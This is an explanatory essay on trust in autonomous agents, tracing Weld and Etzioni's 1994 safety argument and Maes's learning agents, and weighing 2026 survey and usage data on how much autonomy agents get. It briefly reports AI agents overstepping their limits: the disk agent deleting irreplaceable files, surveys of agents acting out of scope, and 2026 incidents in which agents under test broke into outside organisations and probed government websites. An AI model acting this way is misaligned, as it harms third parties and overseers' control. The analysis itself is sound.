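# Trust in autonomous agents: behavioural guarantees and the limits mistrust sets on adoption

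## Why might people refuse a useful agent that comes without guarantees?

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person deciding each step. An example is a program that is told to free some disk space, works out which commands to use and runs them, unlike a mail filter, which only applies rules its owner wrote. Delegation means giving such an agent a task together with the power to act on it, such as a password, permission to alter files or a payment card. The power matters as much as the task because the agent can also do damage with the commands it needs for the job.

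Researchers were building such agents by the early 1990s. In *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1995) described the Internet Softbot (short for "software robot"), which their group at the University of Washington had built. Its user stated a goal, and the program assembled a sequence of Unix commands, ran them, and retried when one failed. It could monitor disk use, keep the contents of an archive directory compressed, or search several online directories for a person's e-mail address. It was a prototype that rarely ran for more than a few days without a reboot, but its owner already had to decide how much to let it do. Granted autonomy is how much an agent may do without approval. It ranges from only reading, through proposing actions for a person to approve, to acting alone, and an owner can grant the same program more or less of it.

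### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on psychology, sociology and engineering, defines trust in a way that suits machines as well as people. It describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Nobody needs to trust a program whose result is certain or whose failure would do them no harm.

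Lee and See distinguish trust in this sense, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the behaviour of using the agent and acting on its results. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a controller and still leave it off because switching it on takes longer than doing the job by hand, and an overworked operator may rely on a machine she doubts. The number of people who use an agent is therefore only a rough measure of how many trust it. Both trust and reliance differ from trustworthiness, which is the agent's actual fitness to be relied on, regardless of what anyone believes about it.

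Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. Lee and See describe two ways in which reliance goes wrong, using terms from Parasuraman and Riley. Disuse is rejecting an agent that would have served well, and misuse is relying on one beyond what it can do. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. For misuse, they cite pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not take manual control while it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to notice or correct a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. An agent that writes its own plan has far more latitude than an autopilot, and there is no obvious reason why people should judge it better.

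People can also trust a machine with one function and not another, which Lee and See call functional specificity. Someone might sensibly trust a disk-cleaning agent to compress old files but not to delete any.

People are sometimes right to refuse an agent. A person who denies an unreliable program access to her files has judged it correctly. But she loses out if she refuses an agent that would have served her well because she has no way to know that it would. Trustworthy and untrustworthy agents can look alike until they behave differently.

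### The argument of 1994

In an early conference paper, *The First Law of Robotics*, the same two Washington researchers clearly stated the claim that this problem would hold agents back (Weld and Etzioni, 1994). They subtitled it "a call to arms" and wrote that they wanted to draw attention to their forecast that society will reject autonomous agents unless there is "some credible means of making them safe". The title comes from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround", which gave fictional robots three laws. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being, and the second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the first. Weld and Etzioni took from this the design principle that an agent should rank avoiding harm above following instructions.

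The argument rests on two scenarios. In the first, a construction robot is told to fill a pothole. It does so, but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In the second, a software agent must bring disk use below 90 per cent. It succeeds, but its owner then finds that it deleted irreplaceable LaTeX files (a format many scientists use to write papers) without first copying them to tape.

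The agent in the disk story did what its user typed, and disk use fell below 90 per cent. It had no bug and no hostile purpose. But the user also wanted to keep her papers, which she had not said, and deleting them was the sort of action the task required. A more capable agent would not necessarily do better, since skill at freeing disk space includes skill at finding large files to remove.

Weld and Etzioni concluded that an agent told to free disk space should refuse if it can do so only by destroying valuable files. It should leave the disk full and report that it could not comply. They thought the agent should still carry out an order that requires leaving a file uncompressed, because they ranked direct instructions above tidiness and below safety. They built this ranking into a planning method, but offered its details as an illustration, not as the right way to formalise harm.

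A year later Etzioni and Weld wrote more bluntly that a powerful software agent is "more dangerous than desirable" without some guarantee that it respects its owner's goals and interests. Yet in the same article they predicted strong demand from novices, busy executives and people on slow connections, who would refuse to search the internet themselves and prefer to delegate to reliable agents. They saw safety as one of the research problems standing in the way of such agents.

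Set out in steps, with the missing links filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. An agent is broadly useful only if it has the power to take actions that could cause serious loss. (Mostly conceptual: to delegate a task is to delegate the means.)
2. An agent can carry out an instruction correctly and still cause such a loss. (Empirical, though a single real case would establish it.)
3. Before they delegate, people cannot tell how likely a given agent is to do this. (Empirical.)
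4. People who face a serious loss of unknown likelihood will keep the task for themselves or check every step. (Empirical.)
5. For many tasks, checking every step costs about as much as the agent saves. (Empirical, and different for each task.)
6. Nothing short of a credible guarantee will lead people to delegate without those checks. (Empirical.)

Therefore, without credible guarantees, people will refuse many agents that would have served them well, or will supervise the agents so closely that they gain nothing from using them.

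The argument depends mostly on claims about how people behave, and Weld and Etzioni offered no data on that. Their paper contains scenarios, definitions and an algorithm. The forecast that people would refuse such agents motivated the technical work, and testing whether it holds today would require surveys and usage figures.

Two of the steps look doubtful even without such figures. The pilots and the ship's crew are evidence against the claim that people hold back from unknown risks, since they did not hold back enough. People who have watched a machine work for months may also stop asking how likely it is to fail. If that is the normal pattern, people will refuse agents without guarantees too rarely.

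Some history counts against the claim that people will accept an agent only with a guarantee. Norman (1997), in *How Might People Interact with Agents*, recalled that drivers resisted the automatic choke, spark advance and transmission, and that each took decades to win acceptance. Drivers presumably came to trust them through years of uneventful use, without any formal proof. But Norman also noted that most passengers, himself included, would not board a commercial aircraft without a pilot, even though such aircraft could already take off, navigate and fly under automatic control. Familiarity seems to have been enough to win acceptance when a failure meant a stalled car, but not when it meant a crash.

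### What a guarantee consists of

A behavioural guarantee is a backed claim that an agent will or will not behave in a stated way under stated assumptions. It has four parts.

- **The property:** what the agent will do or never do. A precise statement of it is a specification.
- **The assumptions:** what has to be true of the agent and its surroundings for the claim to hold.
- **The strength:** whether the claim covers every case, or holds with a stated probability.
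- **The backer:** who stands behind the claim, and what happens to them if it turns out false.

For the disk agent, a full guarantee might read: in every run, the agent never deletes a file that has no copy on tape, provided that its record of what is on tape is correct and no other program is changing the files, and the vendor will pay for any loss caused by a breach. Each part can separately fall short of what the owner needs. Weld and Etzioni's example of a rule protects files that nobody has written to tape. This only approximates protecting irreplaceable files, because the disk doesn't record whether the owner could replace a file. If a tape copy is months out of date, the rule permits a deletion that destroys recent work. The rule also protects a film that has no tape copy, even if the owner could download it again in ten minutes.

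The assumptions deserve as much suspicion. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about the world's starting state, that nothing else changes the world, and that each action has fully predictable effects. Few shared computers meet these conditions, as Weld and Etzioni acknowledged. They named weakening the assumptions as the most important problem they left open.

Guarantees come in four kinds, depending on what supports them. Proof in advance, or formal verification, is a mathematical proof that a model of the system satisfies the specification. An enforced limit, or run-time enforcement, checks each action the agent proposes and blocks those a rule forbids. Statistical evidence, or empirical assurance, is confidence based on the agent's observed behaviour in tests, trials and use. Institutional backing is a commitment by an auditor, insurer or court to examine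 the agent or to hold someone responsible for the harm it does. A developer can combine several of these in an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

### Trust that an agent earns

Pattie Maes, who was building agents at the MIT Media Lab in the same years, shared the worry. Brandeis' *Agents*, a set of lecture notes on an article she published in 1994, lists the two problems she thought any designer had to solve: competence, or how the agent acquires the knowledge it needs to help, and trust, or how to guarantee that the user feels comfortable delegating to it. Maes wanted to guarantee the user's comfort, whereas Weld and Etzioni wanted to guarantee the agent's conduct.

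Her solution was to let users come to trust an agent gradually. "Trust has to be earned, and that always takes time," she told *Wired* in 1995, in an interview partly preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, an archive of early forecasts about the internet. She compared the agent to a new personal assistant, who starts with small jobs and takes on more as the employer learns what to expect. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) cites Ben Shneiderman, a critic of autonomous interfaces, for the warning that an agent that is sophisticated and independent from its first day would leave users feeling they had lost control.

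The two researchers built a mail agent and a calendar agent on this principle. Each records what its user does and in what situation. When a new message or invitation arrives, the agent finds the most similar past situations (five, in their example), predicts the action the user took in them, and computes a confidence score between 0 and 1:

confidence = (1 − (*d* ÷ *n*) ÷ *e*) × (*m* ÷ 5)

Here *d* is the distance to the closest past situation in which the user took the predicted action, *n* is the number of close situations in which she took it, *e* is the distance to the closest one in which she did something else, and *m* is how many of the five fall within a set maximum distance. Suppose four of the five nearest messages went into one folder, the closest at distance 2, and the fifth, at distance 6, went elsewhere. The score is (1 − 0.5 ÷ 6) × 1, or about 0.92.

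The user sets two thresholds that determine what the agent does next. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests the action and waits. Above a higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and logs what it did in a report she can read at any time. She can set the thresholds separately for each type of action, and Maes and Kozierok suggest higher "do-it" thresholds for actions that are harder to reverse. The autonomy a user grants should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake could do as well as on how often the agent has been right. *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes a similar approach, in which a user may delegate nothing until she is confident in the agent's predictions, and may then let it reply unaided only to invitations for meetings that are some way off. This presumably leaves time to correct a bad reply.

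The agent can also justify a suggestion by pointing to similar earlier cases. In *Life on the Screen* (1995, excerpted in Elon's archive), the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle reported that Maes thought trust grew fastest when agents could explain the basis for their decisions.

Having a mail agent start by watching its user is a cleverer reply to Weld and Etzioni than it first appears, because it challenges the claim that checking an agent's work cancels its benefit. In the early weeks the user still answers her own mail, and comparing the agent's suggestions with her own choices takes a second or two, so supervising it adds almost no work.

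The method has limits, some of which its inventors stated. It needs a repetitive task, or the agent has nothing to learn from. The evidence for it concerned prediction more than trust. Kozierok and Maes tested their calendar agents on simulated meetings for an invented group of a professor, her director and six students, so that part of the work could show the agents improving but not anyone coming to trust them. The confidence score measures how closely a situation resembles earlier ones, but it doesn't measure how bad an error would be. The agent also learns when a user reads the report and objects to something it has already done, which works for a misfiled message but is too late for a deleted thesis.

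Earned trust can also become excessive. In *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Rogers returned to Maes decades after the *Wired* interview and found her as optimistic as ever about personal automation. But she now worried that engineers neglect the human side and that users trust AI tools when they should not, which Lee and See call misuse.

Norman thought that agents needed a computational structure that guarantees everything is under control, and that users also needed social reassurance. They should be able to see what the agent has done, refuse expensive actions in advance, trace its steps and undo the ones they dislike. He expected people to want complete reports at first and find them annoying later, but never to give up the option, just as they like to be able to check their bank statements even though they seldom find an error. He also thought the public's lack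 of confidence in automation was justified, given how often large systems had failed. On that view, people would not use an agent if they could not see that it was under control, and reassuring them without that control would be a kind of deception.

### What a guarantee is worth to the person delegating

A small calculation shows when each approach is enough. The figures are invented, but the structure holds for any task. Let *b* be the benefit of having the agent do the job, *p* the chance that it causes a serious loss while doing it, and *L* the size of that loss. Delegating without checking pays, on average, when

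*b* > *p* × *L*.

People can instead inspect every action before the agent takes it. If inspection catches every harmful action, there is no loss, and delegating with checks is worthwhile when *b* exceeds the cost of checking. When neither condition holds, it is sensible to do the job by hand or leave it undone.

The disk agent saves its owner $20 worth of time by freeing space. The disk also holds files that would cost her $50,000 to recreate, perhaps several months of research. Delegating without checks is then worthwhile only if *p* is below 20 ÷ 50,000, or 1 in 2,500. She has used the program only a dozen times, which is too few to show that it meets this standard.

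Checking the agent's choices may not make it worth using. If she needs ten seconds to look at each file it proposes to delete, and values her time at $60 an hour, then checking 120 files takes twenty minutes and uses up the whole $20, and disks that need cleaning often hold thousands of files.

Now suppose a guarantee rules out irreversible deletion, for instance because the agent can only move files to an archive she can recover them from. A mistake then costs her an afternoon of restoring files, say $200. The agent may pick the wrong files just as often as before, but delegation is now worthwhile whenever *p* is below 1 in 10.

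| Agent | Benefit | Loss if it errs | Unchecked delegation pays if the chance of error is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| May delete anything | $20 | $50,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Cannot delete irreversibly | $20 | $200 | 1 in 10 |
| Cannot delete irreversibly, and declines a quarter of requests | $15 on average | $200 | about 1 in 13 |

The last row allows for the usefulness an agent loses when its guarantee requires it to refuse some requests. Such an agent can also be tiresome. Weld and Etzioni guessed that users would find it "extremely annoying" if an agent also tried to stop them from making mistakes of their own. At these figures the loss is small compared with the gain, but it would exceed the gain if a rule blocked nine requests in ten.

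The same arithmetic shows the limits of gradual trust. If the confidence score of Maes's agents is treated as the probability that an action is right, acting alone breaks even at a "do-it" threshold of 1 − *b* ÷ *L*, which is 0.90 for the reversible mistake and 0.9996 for the irreversible one. A few weeks of observation can reasonably support the lower threshold. The higher one is out of reach because the formula gives a perfect score of 1 after only five close matches with the same action and no contrary case in memory, and five cases cannot distinguish an agent that errs once in 2,500 runs from one that errs once in 50. The user can set the threshold for deletion at 1, which no score can exceed, so that the agent always has to ask, but she is then relying on an enforced limit instead of earned trust.

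Guarantees can change the decision in three ways. Some lower *p*, as a check that blocks forbidden deletions does by making the loss less likely. Others lower *L*, as the archive does, or as compensation from an insurer would for losses that money can repair. A guarantee can also reduce the owner's uncertainty about *p* while leaving the agent unchanged.

Suppose she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the agent is excellent, with a 1 in 100,000 risk of destroying her files on any run, and a 10 per cent chance that it has a flaw that raises the risk to 1 in 100. The average risk is then about 1 in 1,000, and the expected loss is about $50 a run against a benefit of $20. She should refuse, even though the agent is probably excellent and the expected loss would be only 50 cents a run if it is. She would have to be about 96 per cent sure that the flaw is absent before it made sense to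 delegate. If she could get evidence that settled the matter, there is a 90 per cent chance that it would lead her to accept the same program she now refuses. Weld and Etzioni predicted this kind of refusal, in which a good agent goes unused even though its owner has reasoned correctly.

A guarantee can also make checking cheaper. If the agent provably never touches a file that lacks a backup unless its owner approves, she can ignore the thousand backed-up files and check only the other thirty. That takes five minutes and costs $5, which makes supervised delegation worthwhile again.

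The model assumes people are indifferent to risk, but most are not when the sum is large. An owner who could not absorb a $50,000 loss will want *p* well below 1 in 2,500, and there may be no sum that justifies risking files with sentimental or scientific value. People also misjudge small probabilities, so the calculation shows what would be reasonable and only loosely predicts what people do.

It also leaves out other people who might get hurt. The owner of the disk agent bears the loss herself, so she has every reason to be careful. The contractor who sends out the pothole robot benefits from the repair but puts motorists at risk without giving them a say. His own *L* may be close to zero, in which case he will delegate at almost any *p*. The motorists would then have to refuse the robot themselves, through a highway authority or a court, and they could do so even if the robot's customers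 were satisfied.

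## Is mistrust limiting the use of AI agents?

Weld and Etzioni's forecast could come true in two ways. People might refuse to use agents, or they might use them but allow so little autonomy that most of the benefit is lost. Surveys often don't distinguish between the two, because a company whose agent looks up phone numbers and one whose agent signs contracts will both report using agents. By late 2026, refusal seems uncommon among large companies. Tight limits on what agents may do seem common, but it is much harder to show that mistrust explains them.

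### Use has grown

Programmers took up agents quickly. In surveys by the programming site Stack Overflow, 31 per cent of developers said they used AI agents in 2025, and 59 per cent said so in a smaller follow-up in April 2026 (cited in Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that showed signs of a coding agent more than doubled after late 2025.

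Large companies report even wider use. *51% of Executives Say Internal Barriers Hold AI Back More Than Technology*, a November 2026 study by the payments trade publisher PYMNTS, reports that 89 per cent of large US companies use agents. In a Forrester Consulting survey of 409 senior technology managers, described by Express Computer, 86 per cent of organisations had moved past the pilot stage.

The software company Camunda found that 71 per cent of organisations use agents but that only 11 per cent of use cases reached production, meaning live operation, in the previous year, according to TechRadar's *Companies confess their agentic AI goals aren't really working out*. This is much gloomier than Forrester's figure, but both can be right because Forrester counted organisations and Camunda's 11 per cent counts use cases. A company that tried ten agents and kept one has moved past the pilot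 stage, even though the other nine never went live.

Ordinary businesses lag well behind. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used about 117,000 responses to a US Census Bureau survey to estimate that about 18 per cent of firms use AI, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, as reported by TechInformed, puts the share of firms at just over 21 per cent for the second quarter of 2026. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that the share of firms with ten or more employees that use AI almost tripled between late 2023 and June 2026. These figures cover all AI, including chatbots that take no actions, so the share of firms using agents must be lower.

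### How much autonomy organisations say they grant

Answers about autonomy depend heavily on the wording of the question. Several large surveys from 2026 asked executives roughly the same thing:

- EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a December press release from the consulting firm, covers 1,754 business and government leaders.
- EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports on 1,667 executives whom IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed between April and June.
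- Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers by the polling firm Vanson Bourne.
- Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* ("Only 10% of companies allow AI agents to make decisions without a human"), a Russian article, covers a survey of more than 1,300 executives by the outsourcing firm Tata Consultancy Services (TCS).

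| Survey | What the organisation lets its AI do | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pogorelec (Vanson Bourne) | Act on its own | Over half |
| EconoTimes (IBM) | Act across workflows | 48% |
| EY | Make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
| PYMNTS, November | Complete tasks with approval, or act independently | 20% |
| Sostav (TCS) | Decide in several business functions without a person's agreement | 10% |

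A company whose agent refunds small purchases on its own would belong in the first and fourth rows but not the last. The differences between rows are therefore weak evidence of how trust varies between the groups of executives, and they don't show a trend.

PYMNTS found that 78 per cent of large companies "would limit agents to reading company directories". The wording is hypothetical, and a directory is a small part of what an agent might read. *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), an earlier PYMNTS study, surveyed 60 technology executives in May about firms in wholesale, retail and construction. Every wholesale firm, 90 per cent of retailers and 85 per cent of construction firms let agents only look things up. If each industry had about 20 respondents, the 5 per cent of retailers that let an agent act with approval were a single company.

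That sample is small, but it separates using AI from letting it act on its own better than most samples do. The wholesale firms used AI for 35 of the 75 tasks that PYMNTS tracked, more than the other two groups, so they were evidently not avoiding the technology. They were also the most uniform in denying agents the power to act.

A single EY survey shows a similar drop in use as tasks become riskier. Eighty-three per cent of organisations use agents for low-risk internal work such as summarising documents, and 60 per cent use them for tasks that involve customers. Only 21 per cent let agents initiate financial transactions, and 19 per cent let them sign and execute contracts. Weld and Etzioni would expect organisations to delegate less as the possible loss rises. But the same pattern would appear if agents were worse at contracts than at summaries, or if company rules required a human signature.

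The sharpest reported change appears in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), from the technology publication VentureBeat. In July, 75 per cent of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already let some changes go live based on automated tests alone, or were building towards this within a year. In August, 56 per cent said so. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

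VentureBeat drew the two samples separately, each from readers and panel members who chose to take part. August's had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. More respondents had the final say over AI purchases than in July, but the fall also appeared within that group, from 88 to 61 per cent, so the change in who responded does not fully explain it.

The share of respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31 to 59 per cent in the same month. Few companies adopt software that fast, so the two samples probably differed in ways that VentureBeat did not measure. Those differences may also explain some of the fall in willingness.

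The 56 per cent also combines the 32 per cent who already allow unreviewed changes with the 24 per cent who are preparing to. The total could fall because companies shelved their plans, even if none withdrew any permission an agent already had.

### The reasons people give

Many of the firms that report a lack of trust in AI agents also sell products or services meant to address it. The software company Boomi commissioned Forrester's survey, in which only 34 per cent of respondents said they trust the actions their agents take. Boomi's chief executive concluded that "the trust problem with agentic AI is really a data problem", and Boomi sells software that connects companies' data and applications. Camunda recommends "agentic orchestration", which it sells. In TechRadar's *Rebuilding trust in AI with responsible adoption*, an executive at the consultancy Capgemini Invent writes of AI, "It’s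 stumbling because people don’t trust it", and recommends governance and training.

A commercial motive influences which questions a sponsor asks and which answer leads the press release, though it doesn't make a percentage false. Boomi's own numbers can support a different headline. If 86 per cent of organisations are past the pilot stage and 66 per cent do not say they trust their agents' actions, then at least 52 per cent deployed agents without trusting them. Forrester also found that 77 per cent of the organisations least ready for agents were moving into production anyway.

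Official surveys are not run by companies selling AI, and some ask non-users why they don't use it. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports the state's results from the Census Bureau's survey, collected between November 2025 and February 2026. The Bureau asked firms that did not expect to use AI in the next six months why not. About 63 per cent said AI was not applicable to their business, 22 per cent cited lack of knowledge, 22 per cent cited concerns about privacy or security, and 7 per cent cited cost. The NC Department of Commerce adds that 13 per cent thought the technology was not mature enough.

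These percentages refer only to firms with no plans to use AI. NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that these firms make up 56.4 per cent of all businesses, so about 12 per cent of all businesses cited privacy or security and about 7 per cent cited immaturity. Even if all these answers expressed mistrust and no firm gave both, mistrust would account for at most a fifth of businesses, while more than a third answered "not applicable". The state's adoption figures closely match the country's, though only around one in ten of the firms approached nationally replied.

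Some firms that answer "not applicable" may mistrust AI. For example, a firm might choose that answer because handing its invoices to AI seems too reckless to consider. But many of these businesses probably just see no place for AI in their work.

Many British firms had concerns about data security and accuracy, but for most of them these concerns did not prevent or delay deployment, according to the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*. The research, described in the *AI Adoption Research Report* from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, used 3,500 telephone interviews between February and May 2025 with the person responsible for technology. At that time, most firms had not yet had a chance to give an agent much power, and worries about accuracy may matter more when the software can act on its errors.

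The public expresses more distrust than businesses do. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) summarises a survey, conducted with the accounting firm KPMG, of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Over half were unwilling to trust AI. The question was about AI in general, and it measured people's attitudes, which, as Lee and See stressed, need not determine whether they rely on a system.

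*Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, in which 51 per cent said they never used a chatbot. Among these non-users, 60 per cent called lack of interest a major reason, 54 per cent named concern about their personal information, and 45 per cent distrusted the accuracy of the answers. *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026) similarly reports Gallup's finding that nearly half of workers who did not use AI had ethical objections or concerns about privacy and security.

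Pew asked non-users about five reasons it had chosen, some of which they might not have thought of themselves, and this can greatly affect the results. In *Taking no seriously*, a blog post by the AI developer Inflection AI, people first explained in their own words why they did not want AI tools and then chose from 25 possible reasons. They ticked 6.2 on average. Environmental impact was ticked most often, by 62 per cent, though barely 7 per cent had raised it unprompted. Half ticked data and privacy, which almost nobody had volunteered. By far the most common answer in people's own words was that they had no use for AI tools.

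Surveys that offer mistrust as an option will tend to overstate how many people would change their behaviour if that mistrust were relieved. People who tick the box do have the worry, but it may not have been on their minds until they were asked. On present evidence, more people and small firms stay away from AI because they see no obvious use for it than because they mistrust it.

### What else holds agents back

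Camunda's respondents named business risk (84 per cent), transparency (80 per cent) and compliance (66 per cent) as the main hurdles. Nearly half also said their agents worked in silos, without the full context. More trust would not fix this, because an agent that cannot reach the sales database, for example, can only work as a chatbot. In the TCS survey, 44 per cent of executives said important information was stuck inside departments or scattered across documents, and 39 per cent of organisations were still working out whether results justified computing costs.

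Three-quarters of IBM's respondents said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. Some of this delay is organised mistrust, since a risk committee's job is to question proposals. But a bank may also have to document a new system because a regulator requires it, whether or not its managers trust the agent.

Developers who already use coding agents often have a simpler reason than mistrust for not delegating. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked 203 of them when they chose to work without an agent. Fifty-nine per cent did so when the job was quicker or easier to do themselves, 51 per cent when they wanted to understand a problem or practise a skill, and 38 per cent when guiding the agent would take more effort than doing the job. Only 9 per cent said cost and usage limits had no effect on their use.

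*Companies Are Investing in AI, Despite Trusting It Less* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of companies surveyed by the software vendor Riverbed increased their AI spending even as hesitation rose by 4 points. Ninety-one per cent said returns met or exceeded their goals, up from 87 per cent in 2025.

This is strong evidence against any claim that people will refuse to use agents at all until they have guarantees. Mistrust may still keep use below the level it would otherwise reach, because falling prices and better models could raise adoption even while mistrust slowed the rise. Measuring that effect would require knowing how fast adoption would have grown if people had trusted agents more, and none of these surveys provides that comparison.

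Cautious companies may also have judged their agents correctly. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61 per cent of organisations that test before deployment had seen an agent or other AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that reached customers. A survey by the research firm EMA found that 65 per cent of enterprises had seen AI agents act out of scope (Mascellino, 2026). EY found that 99 per cent of organisations had dealt with an agent error, or a near miss that someone blocked in time, within a year, but it did not ask how serious these were.

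A company that removes an agent's write access after seeing it exceed its instructions is adjusting its trust to the evidence. Mistrust does cause this limit, but the remedy would be a better agent or a smaller possible loss. Reassuring the company about its current agent would only make its judgement worse. Lee and See's term "disuse" applies only if the agent would have served well, and hardly any of these surveys tried to find out whether it would.

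### What users of coding agents do

Usage records show what people do, which can differ from what they say. The most detailed ones come from Anthropic, which profits when customers delegate more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses these requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code.

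Most of the prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so a high approval rate is not in itself a sign of misplaced trust. Users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of its individual actions, so they seem to have checked the direction of the work more closely than its steps.

Wu and colleagues' survey found the same division. Sixty-five per cent of developers stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34 per cent did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Sixty-four per cent often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, including 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files and 36 per cent for connecting to the internet or other outside tools. Developers who carefully read most or all of the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions: 61 per cent often approved some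 without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the rest.

Someone who checks only the finished code will miss a deletion by the disk-cleaning agent, because the deletion leaves no trace there.

Many developers neither do a task themselves nor check every action an agent takes, although one step in the 1994 argument held that people facing a serious loss of unknown likelihood would do one or the other. Developers were worried, with 62 per cent very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands and 64 per cent about excessive permissions. But those who worried more were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access, and those who granted more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review.

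Experience with agents seems to increase trust in them, as Maes expected. Anthropic's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for longer were more likely to let it run with no manual approval, and the company attributes this gradual change to growing trust. It concedes that some users may instead have disliked the original setting, which required approval of every action, and just taken time to change it. Wu and colleagues note that the experienced users in these records also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

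*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* also concludes that users give models less autonomy than the models can handle. If so, disuse occurs even among enthusiasts. An outside test would be more convincing, since capability on a test task is weak evidence of how much damage a rare mistake could do on a particular user's machine.

The best support for the thesis in this group comes from developers. Wu and colleagues asked them what would make them grant agents more autonomy, and more than half of the answers involved making agents bounded, observable or reversible. Respondents also wanted reliability, but many evidently wanted limits on the damage agents could do as well. The researchers recruited the developers through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, so they don't represent the profession, and people are not always right about what would change their behaviour. Still,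 they named conditions that a designer could meet and then test.

Data on developers who already use agents also leaves out people who were too wary to install one and managers who banned agents. Such data can therefore show that users trust agents too much, but not how many people avoid agents because they mistrust them.

### Fear of driverless cars, and the people who ride in them

Driverless taxis are in one respect a clearer test than office agents of whether mistrust limits use. A user can restrict an office agent to read-only access, but a passenger has to give a driverless taxi full autonomy for the trip.

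In an American Automobile Association survey reported in early 2025, 61 per cent of US drivers said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 13 per cent said they would trust one. That April, Alphabet told investors that its subsidiary Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week, about five times as many as a year earlier, though in only a handful of cities.

Both figures can be true, since a taxi service can fill its cars with a small minority of residents. Ridership also depends on how many cars the company has put on the road and where regulators let them drive. The growth in ridership shows that widespread fear did not prevent a market from forming, but not how many more people would have ridden if they had been less afraid. To find that out, researchers would need to follow residents of the same city before and after the service arrived, and ask those who still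 took ordinary taxis why.

The case also suggests caution about surveys on agents. Most of the drivers who told the association they were afraid had probably never had the chance to ride, so they were predicting how they would react to something unfamiliar. Executives who say what they would let an agent do are in much the same position.

### The incidents of summer 2026

A run of security incidents in 2026 gave people a new reason to mistrust agents. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a security evaluation, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude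 models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September the Associated Press reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed US government websites.

In the first case the victim went public before the developer knew the cause, but outsiders learned of the others largely because a developer chose to announce them. Customers could not have known how many similar incidents had gone unreported, so it is hard to say how far their trust should have fallen. The agents were also being tested inside AI companies, so a firm that uses an agent to process invoices could learn only a little about its own risk from these incidents.

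VentureBeat's fall from July to August fits the timing of the incidents. Plumb points out that it came before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive published an essay calling for slower AI development, so the essay cannot explain it. She adds that the data do not establish what caused it. The survey used different samples in the two months and included no question about the incidents, so it cannot separate their effect from a change in who answered.

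Later surveys don't show a general retreat. In November, PYMNTS found that 78 per cent of firms would limit agents to reading, compared with 85 to 100 per cent in May, but the May study covered only three industries. EY's 41 per cent, published in December, has no earlier wave to compare it with. Riverbed did measure a change over time, a 4-point rise in hesitation, but the rise is small and might have begun before July.

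Wu and colleagues surveyed developers in the weeks after the main disclosures, and 73 per cent knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Of these, 70 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, so the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for recruitment method. The odds of often approving actions without close review were still 2.76 times as high in the aware group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78).

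If awareness of incidents made developers much warier of approving actions, we would expect the opposite difference. But this result doesn't establish that hearing about incidents makes people careless. More experienced or more confident developers may follow such news more closely, and the question covered lesser problems, such as passwords left in generated code, as well as break-ins.

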